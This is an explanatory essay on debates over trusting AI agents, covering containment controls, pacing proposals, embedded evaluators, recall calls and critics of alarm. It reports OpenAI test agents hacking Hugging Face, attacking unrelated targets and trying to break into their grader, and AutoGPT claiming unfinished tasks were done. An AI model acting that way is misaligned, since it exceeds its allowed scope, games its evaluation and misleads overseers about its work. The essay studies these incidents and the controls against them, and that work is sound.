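Companies guard against their own engineers by having several people approve sensitive commands or review code, and *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* points out that these methods rely on human labour. AI systems need broad and detailed access, as insiders do, but they can also outnumber the people guarding against them, as outside attackers can. If the wholesaler's agent makes 60 payments a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one properly, the checks take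 ten hours a day and the firm may as well do without the agent. Checking only the six largest or strangest payments would take an hour, but the firm would then depend on the rule that selects them.

Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which sells cloud storage and document management to businesses, supported Nadella and said AI would need a "zero trust era". Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or program gets access merely because others consider it trustworthy. The name can be misleading, because the wholesaler still relies on its agent to pay dozens of bills a day, although it has moved much of its trust to the bank's limits, the records and the employee who can stop the agent.

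The firm also needs the agent to be good at its job. Controls can block a £9,000 payment to a stranger, but they can't make the agent match invoices correctly, and an agent that left half the genuine bills unpaid would be useless even if it were well contained. Nadella's statement that the most trustworthy system lets us "trust the model the least" makes sense as a claim about how much harm a model can do, but the firm still needs evidence that the model is competent.

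### Who pays for the controls

Under Nadella's proposals, the company that uses the model would pay for much of the testing, the separate records and the staff who can stop an agent. Gina Neff's complaint that Google passes the problem to its users applies here too. A large bank may have a team to run such controls, but a wholesaler with 30 employees probably does not.

The best reply is that only the buyer can do some of this work. The model's maker doesn't know which accounts belong to the wholesaler's suppliers or how large a normal bill is. Putting all the legal blame on the provider wouldn't make the buyer safe either. The wholesaler might recover its £9,000 after a year in court but lose the unpaid supplier in the meantime. Friedman makes a similar point about customers' data in *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, arguing that contracts create legal obligations but don't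 prove that a provider has met them flawlessly, and that the remedies may not make up for the practical damage of a breach.

This reply shows that buyers have a responsibility, but it doesn't reduce the provider's. Two parties can share the blame for one loss, as when a driver ignores a warning light on a car that left the factory with bad brakes. On 1 October, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to hold both developers and operators of AI accountable for hacking incidents, Hindustan Times reported. Eight days later, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. Nadella's principle of disclosure also requires providers to take part, because the wholesaler can report that its agent misbehaved,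 but the provider is much better placed to look for the same fault among its other customers.

### What Microsoft would gain

A wholesaler that can't build its own controls will have to buy them, and Microsoft is an obvious seller, since it already supplies companies with AI models and the infrastructure to run them. Javaid Sofi made a similar criticism in ProMarket of Nadella's June 2026 essay, which advised companies to keep the ability to switch between models. Sofi agreed with the advice but argued that it would direct investment towards Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which benefits whichever model wins. He wanted customers to be able to switch cloud providers as well. Another commentary on the essay, *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, argued that Nadella was protecting Microsoft's role as the "control plane", the layer from which a company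 governs its AI systems.

The October essay fits the same strategy. In November 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft had not wanted to be "a hoster for one company" and that he expected many kinds of AI model to coexist (Albergotti, 2025, *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0*). The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* later summarised the company's offer as cheaper models and more control for customers. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Nadella was warning businesses that AI laboratories were stealing their know-how. Levie was open about the commercial side and saw "a huge opportunity right now" for those who build such protections.

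Nadella may still be right about what buyers need even though he is selling it, and anyone can examine his argument without taking his word for it. Apollo Research, which evaluates models but has no cloud business to promote, also recommends continuous evaluation and monitoring for models in high-stakes government work. A more useful test is whether Microsoft would accept the same reasoning about itself. If the wholesaler gets its model, payment controls, records and audit tools from Microsoft, one company controls both the system and the evidence about it, and Nadella objects to a model being in that position. To be consistent, he would let the wholesaler take its rules and records with it when it leaves Azure, which is close to what Sofi asked for.

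### Whether anyone would stop the agent in time

An emergency brake works only if someone notices the problem. Suppose an attacker gains control of the wholesaler's agent, which begins paying £400 a minute into false accounts. If an employee notices after three hours, £72,000 has gone, and the brake can only prevent further payments.

Nadella can answer that the brake is only one of several controls, and that limits work even when nobody is watching. If the agent's account holds £30,000, the loss stops at that amount after 75 minutes. The bank's list of approved accounts would block the payments altogether. A £30,000 limit will also hold up genuine bills in a busy week, but the finance manager can raise it when she has a reason.

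Controls are a weaker answer to harm that nobody can limit or reverse. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the first message does the damage, and stopping the agent afterwards won't undo it. The wholesaler would have to either keep the list from the agent, which rules out any job that needs it, or accept that it is trusting the model for this job.

### Setting alignment aside

Clubic observes that Nadella does not discuss alignment, the question of whether a model acts as its makers intended. The omission matters because limits and records help only if somebody can recognise a harmful action, and a more capable model might do harm that looks like ordinary work. Nadella partly concedes this when he writes that "more advanced models will require more advanced containment technologies". He calls for common standards but, as The Vanguard USA notes, does not say who would write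 and enforce them.

In his defence, the wholesaler has bills to pay now and cannot align a model it rents. Microsoft has also addressed model design separately, in principles for its most advanced models that its AI researchers published on 14 September. These rule out engineering the models to escape human control or deceive users. NDTV Profit says the essay complements the principles by covering security around the model, while they cover its behaviour.

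Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, which builds the company's own models, backed Satya Nadella, his chief executive. He called containment an engineering and governance challenge and compared it with safety measures for aircraft, cars, nuclear materials, food and medicines. Business Standard cautions that such replies do not amount to an industry consensus. Suleyman's examples also imply stricter requirements for model makers than Nadella's essay does. Airlines train their crews and maintain their aircraft, but the manufacturer must first satisfy a regulator that the design is safe to fly. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the wholesaler would have to keep its payment limits, and the model's maker would have to produce evidence about the model before selling it.

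## The view that AI should be slowed or withdrawn until trust is earned

Nadella would let companies keep using models they can't trust, as long as controls around the models limit the harm. Others share his distrust but want AI companies to develop models more slowly or take some products off the market. They disagree about how much should stop and what would have to happen before it resumed.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that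 slowing down to work on their alignment felt like trying to study human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants a slowdown, partly because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It is one sentence long, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs a smaller AI company. Willison (2026) noted that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, had signed it by 2 August.

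The letter's signatories ask Washington to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Despite that headline, they want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Somebody could therefore sign while believing that AI should advance at full speed for now. OpenAI endorsed the letter in roughly this spirit, placing the need to pace AI "at some point in the future" in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

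Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to unless they prepare early. For example, two rivals that agree to limit training in an emergency need a way to measure each other's training, and they are unlikely to develop one during the emergency itself.

### Amodei's case for pacing now

In September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed and argued that companies must slow down now. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them.

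Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as that one, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He assumes that capabilities will keep rising quickly while alignment stays the same. As of early December 2026, it is too early to check his forecast.

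According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts and reported a 12% probability that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. The survey counts losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the botnet Amodei describes would qualify. The comparison is loose, however, because the estimate also covers attacks that people deliberately carry out with AI.

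Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He is not calling for a halt to training or technical progress. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways he would use the time, including testing models more, reducing operational mistakes and improving interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model.

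His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors may need an exemption from US antitrust law before they can discuss this, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains.
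3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae objected that this step lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. That objection became somewhat weaker on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

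Amodei says a six-week delay is substantial when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company improving twice as fast would have to stop for half of every year to return to its earlier pace. Six weeks is less than an eighth of a year, and Anthropic postponed one stage of one model's training while other work continued.

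A second measure, a waiting period, targets recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model do research on future models, and that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI could build its successor in two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle, and a 90-day wait would stretch it from 14 days to 104. The rule has little effect at today's speeds but would have much more if AI sped up its own development, provided that older models couldn't do the same research in the meantime.

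Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would hold power over it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic's June proposal for regulation partly addresses this second complaint because it would exempt small start-ups. It would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Le Pogam's concern about officials remains.

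### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September, Amodei pledged that independent evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman replied that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

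The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators said embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

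Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR on 15 October. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that this is hard to settle because information a company regards as intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks.

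OpenAI took longer. In October it fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

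| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined information, but it has no veto over findings | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
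| What evaluators may say about removals | They may question them in public | They may explain how removals affect their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because employees aren't limited to four months with selected material. Anthropic has come closer to its own promise, although it has given only METR its highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

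Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Even so, METR produced a useful estimate of Anthropic's speed by reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The estimate makes Anthropic's six-week delay look smaller. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

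### Altman at the United Nations and Hassabis in Dublin

Altman had moved towards Amodei's view during the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that people might become unable to understand advanced AI systems or intervene when something went wrong. He also warned that one company, person or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on everyone else.

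According to Rai's report of the speech, Altman said that companies should not take excessive risks to stay ahead of competitors. He called for international standards for assessing capabilities and safety measures, faster reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about threats. His second warning complicates the case for slowing down, because power may become concentrated in a careless company if only the careful ones slow down.

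Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the recent hacking incidents early warning shots at a summit in Dublin in October. He said current systems can't yet cause as much damage as may become possible, but major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments don't strengthen their security. That date falls within the period of Amodei's botnet forecast, although both men may be reasoning from the same few incidents.

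Hassabis proposed security practices like those of the biological and nuclear sectors, and an international body that could require certification based on a model's capabilities and risks. Certification wouldn't necessarily slow developers whose models pass, but it would make release depend on evidence, whereas a fixed delay ends whether or not a model has become safer. Amodei tries to combine the two approaches by saying Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

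### What researchers from the laboratories say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.) He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press.

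Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marcus reproduces both posts in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026).

These statements are good evidence of what some researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that the probability is 10% rather than 1% or 30%, because there is no record of similar events to calculate it from. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he works on the problem and a company with a plan could publish it.

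In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, made the more modest claim that the industry still operates too much like a start-up, with controls and back-up systems nowhere near those the world expects of a nuclear power station. Robinson describes himself as a writer, not a scientist, but says he knows the conditions in which people do safety work. Outsiders could check his claim, for example by having an embedded evaluator count how often a company skipped a required safety review, whereas they can't observe a 10% chance of extinction.

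### Marcus's recall and the car with defective brakes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quotes Robinson in support of a stronger remedy, a temporary recall of AI agents imposed by the US government. He wrote *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) on 10 October, after *The New York Times* reported a new incident involving Anthropic's agents. He argued that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted" and should leave the market "just like a car with defective brakes" until companies can fix them. He considers the government's request that companies disclose incidents far too weak.

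Marcus had asked for less in an earlier interview for PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, where he proposed industry standards that would evolve over time and require companies to monitor their agents and check that their test environments work. But he already distrusted agents before the summer's incidents. In February, he wrote in UnHerd's *Moltbook won’t save you* (2026) that agents inherit their language models' errors, which are hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. AutoGPT, an early agent, tended to report that it had finished tasks when it had not. Such errors are more dangerous when an agent has a user's passwords. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and Marcus says he does not worry much about extinction because humans are too widespread and resilient.

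One way the comparison with brakes works well is that an unreliable agent, like a car with bad brakes, can endanger people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face had not agreed to rely on the agents that attacked it. Telling users to check an agent's work, as Altman and Pichai do with chatbots, does little to protect people in that position. A regulator can also order a recall before a fatal crash occurs.

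The comparison with a car recall works less well when we ask how the recall would end. A carmaker can identify the faulty part, replace it and test whether the car stops within a set distance. As Nadella complains, nobody can trace an agent's behaviour to a faulty part, and there is no agreed test for a repaired agent. Marcus calls the recall temporary, but without such a test it could last indefinitely, or end when a company announces that it has fixed the problem.

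It is also unclear how often agents fail. In September Marcus reported in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. The failure rate depends on how many tasks agents performed. If there were 50,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 1,000 for 50 million tasks but one in 100,000 for 5 billion. Even a low rate would not settle the matter in the companies' favour. Brakes that failed once in 10,000 uses would fail someone who brakes 50 times a day about every 200 days, and nobody would call that car safe. What matters is how much harm a single failure can do, so Marcus's argument is strongest for agents that can reach anything on the internet.

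A recall would also miss some of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so removing products from the market wouldn't have stopped them. Elon Musk, who thinks research is unlikely to slow, suggests that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, but this has the same problem. Amodei's evaluators would at least be inside the companies, where such tests are run.

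Marcus and Amodei would both make companies produce evidence before a release. In June Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and he compared it to the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus calls for independent scientific panels like those that review drugs (Marcus, 2026). But Marcus would also withdraw products already on sale until the evidence exists, whereas Anthropic's delay leaves all its current models available.

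### Whether rivals would slow down

The most common objection is that a careful company that slowed down would only hand its lead to a careless one. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which choices that are sensible for each party leave both worse off. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each would still race, because racing lets it take the lead if the other slows down and keeps it from falling behind if the other races.

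Events since September give the objection some support. While Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

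Amodei proposes changing the conditions that produce the dilemma. Embedded evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping an agreement to slow down, so none would have to rely on trust alone, and a law could bind companies that refused to join. He also proposes holding talks with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

But the delay he wants depends heavily on China. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, that delay would use up the whole lead. He therefore needs either China's agreement or export restrictions that slow Chinese companies too. A six-week delay is easier to defend because it would use up at most a quarter of a six-month lead.

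Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger and the danger from China more manageable than Amodei does. He also asks Amodei, in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason. If the other two are enough for him to reject a pause, better verification would not change his mind, and the disagreement is about whether companies can make AI safe while they continue to build it. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes they can.

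### What a recall would take away

People already depend on some of the agents that Marcus would withdraw. In the UnHerd article he mentions the journalist Federico Viticci, whose agent had details of his morning routine and could operate his email, lights and music. Viticci could go back to operating these himself, but a business that had reorganised its work around agents would find it harder to go back.

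Marcus could reply that cars are recalled even though their owners depend on them. He wants agents off the market only until companies can fix them, and only "open-ended" agents with internet access. Chatbots could stay, and perhaps so could a narrow agent that pays approved suppliers on a bank's fixed list. The post does not define "open-ended", so much would depend on how a regulator defined it.

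A complete recall is harder to justify in security, because attackers would not obey it and defenders could be left worse equipped than they are. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations urged hospitals, companies and public institutions to invest in AI-powered defences, and warned that they might have only months to prepare. A regulator could exempt supervised security teams from a recall, but it would then have to decide which agents were safe enough for them.

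Slowing AI could also delay cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people would die because a cure came a year late. This is a stronger argument against a pause in development than against Marcus's recall, since scientists can use a model to study proteins without giving it free access to the internet.

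### Whether safety requires use

Others object that AI systems improve through use, so withdrawing them would remove the experience needed to make them trustworthy. This objection has some merit. Researchers say that tests often can't accurately predict how a system will behave in the real world, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Rare failures may also appear only after many actions, as with the agent that does serious harm once in 10,000 actions.

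In arguing for pacing, Amodei accepts that researchers need capable models to study. But they don't need millions of customers for every experiment. Carmakers learn from accidents on public roads, but they test the brakes on a track first. An AI company could similarly begin with a few users, allow only actions that someone can reverse, and give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates.

Marcus would answer that companies have already had plenty of experience. He wrote in November that in 2022 he had called language models reckless and hard to control, and that the description had fit every model since. He thinks companies have made models more capable without getting comparably better at understanding or controlling them. Developers can learn from use where a system fails, but they still have to find a fix that works in situations they haven't seen.

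## The view that distrust is overdone and trust should grow with use

Marcus thinks AI companies have already had plenty of chances to learn from public use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks public use gives companies their main reason to make AI safe, because customers will abandon agents that misbehave. He and others who want less alarm about AI make three separate claims, sometimes in the same interview: that engineers can make AI safe with ordinary methods, that today's AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that delay would do more harm than AI will.

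These claims have different consequences for trust. If engineers can make agents safe, people should rely on them once the engineers have done so. If AI is too weak to be dangerous, people have less to fear from it but no extra reason to rely on it, since a weak agent may also be a poor assistant. Someone who believes that delay is worse can still think AI is quite dangerous.

### Zuckerberg's argument from competition

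On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for pacing, Zuckerberg wrote on X that AI companies "have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm, so each company can choose a safe pace without an industry-wide agreement. He said Meta had delayed Muse, its new AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He also called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026), so he accepts part of Amodei's first step.

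In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August, Zuckerberg was surprised that many AI developers talk so much about doom, and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. But he also acknowledged the risks of cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI systems that escape human control, as Sunnetci noted in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (2026). He worries that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence, and that unnecessary delay will weaken America's lead over China. He proposes distributing advanced AI widely so that people and competing systems can check one another.

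The Muse delay is some evidence for his argument. By Meta's account, the delay was longer than Anthropic's six weeks, although Meta postponed a release and Anthropic postponed training. Competition works best when the customer suffers the harm and notices it. An agent that books the wrong flight will lose its user, but one that writes convincing scam emails does what its user asks, and the victims are not customers. The victims can sue, but only after the harm, and few companies could pay for damage on the scale of Amodei's botnet.

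### Huang and LeCun on the harm done by alarm

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. In September he told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called the leaders who spread such fears irresponsible (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He considers safety an engineering problem and wants companies to answer to existing laws before anyone writes new ones. He also said that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should". Amodei could agree with that principle, but the two men disagree about how fast is too fast.

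Huang argues that humans can control AI systems because they build them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That conclusion doesn't follow if, as Nadella complains, nobody can trace a model's mistakes.

Hong (2026) wrote in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Huang also compares AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced, and tells governments to regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical harm. But cars became safer partly because regulators required seat belts and crash tests. The attack on Hugging Face was actual harm, so Huang's own standard would allow rules for agents that break into other companies' computers. Nvidia now sells software that confines agents and is meant to stop any that try to leave their limits. The company says this software could have prevented the attack, but that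 claim needs an independent test.

He also argues that the warnings themselves do damage. In January he said they were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. By July he thought the warnings had served their purpose and it was time for a different conversation, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). In September he told Ezra Klein that fear of losing future jobs could put young people off college, Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026). The claim about investment is hard to reconcile with the fact that demand for AI has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company. The claim about college is plausible, and researchers could test it with enrolment figures and surveys.

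Klein had asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang replied that the number was not grounded in science. He is right, since Hinton himself has called such estimates a "wild guess", but Huang's own estimate of 0% lacks evidence too.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He says that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people asked, that the test environments leaked because they were poorly designed, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He considers talk of extinction destructive for a frightened public.

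If LeCun is right, people should think better of the models and worse of the companies that tested them. That offers little comfort to customers, because they depend on both and can still be affected by accidents that the companies could have prevented. His account also conflicts with Amodei's, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

LeCun's research suggests another reason for calm. His company, AMI Labs, develops "world models", AI for the physical world, which he expects to gradually displace language models from their dominant role (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). Someone who thinks language models have little future may conclude that agents built on them will always be too weak to threaten humanity. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without superintelligence.

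Some investors blame the warnings for a public backlash. In August Gavin Baker said Amodei had helped turn Americans against data centres and should be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei answered that ordinary people already distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and that AI companies deserve criticism for not yet delivering the benefits they promised. A Heatmap survey in August found that 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The survey result alone does not show whether Amodei's warnings contributed to this opposition, because people may oppose a data centre over water or electricity without having heard of him.

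### Trump's dismissal

Donald Trump has adopted the case against alarm as a political position. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on a podcast, and they agreed that people were too alarmed. Trump says limits on AI would help China overtake the United States, and that existing criminal and civil law can deal with any problems.

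Trump's posts contain no evidence about how AI systems behave. Anyone reassured by them would be trusting the president to stop harmful AI rather than trusting the AI itself. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a hoax. Less than a month later, his Super Intelligence Force was telling companies to disclose incidents.

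### What too little trust costs

A stronger case for trusting AI more rests on what people lose when they refuse a tool that works, not on forecasts of catastrophe. A piano teacher might get 30 emails a week from pupils' parents, mostly asking to move lessons. If each reply takes her four minutes, she spends two hours a week on them. If an agent wrote the replies and she could check and approve each in half a minute, she would spend 15 minutes a week, saving 70 hours over 40 teaching weeks.

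A teacher who refuses to try a reliable AI agent loses the hours it would save every year, and nobody records the loss as an incident. When public debate covers only the harm agents do, refusing to use them tends to look harmless. Experimenters have found that people sometimes reject advice that is better than their own judgement, though they have also found people following advice that is worse.

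Amodei said in September that companies use "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value that AI could already provide, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He meant that people would still have much to gain from existing models if development froze. His guess also supports the argument for more trust. If it is roughly right, people may lose more by hesitating to use existing tools than by waiting longer for new ones.

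People also learn what to delegate by delegating. The teacher may find that the agent reschedules lessons correctly but offers refunds she never gives. She could not have learned this from a published test, because none includes her rules. She has to try the agent on her own work, in conditions where she will see its mistakes before they matter.

### Jain's intern

Manu Kumar Jain, who heads the Indian arm of the AI company G42, described a gradual approach to trusting AI agents in a post on X in October. NDTV Profit reported that he uses four or five leading agents but has given none of them access to his main email account, his credit card or UPI, India's instant payment system. He worries that an agent might send the wrong email or make an incorrect payment.

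Jain compares an AI agent to a capable intern who hasn't yet earned trust. People give interns more authority as they prove reliable, and he thinks agents must earn authority in much the same way. He says agents should ask for approval before important actions, let users undo mistakes, and keep complete records of what they do and spend.

Jain, much like Zuckerberg, expects the most trusted agent to beat the most capable one, but he won't let any agent pay for things. His caution supports Zuckerberg's argument, because a customer who withholds his credit card gives companies a reason to improve. It also suggests that distrust is not always overdone, since Jain works in the industry and knows several agents well.

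### From drafting an email to sending it alone

The piano teacher could apply Jain's approach in three steps. The times in the table assume she needs two minutes to paste in an email, correct the draft and send it herself.

| Step | What the agent may do | Record that would justify it | Her time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write replies to emails she pastes in, with no access to her account | None, as long as she reads every draft | 60 minutes |
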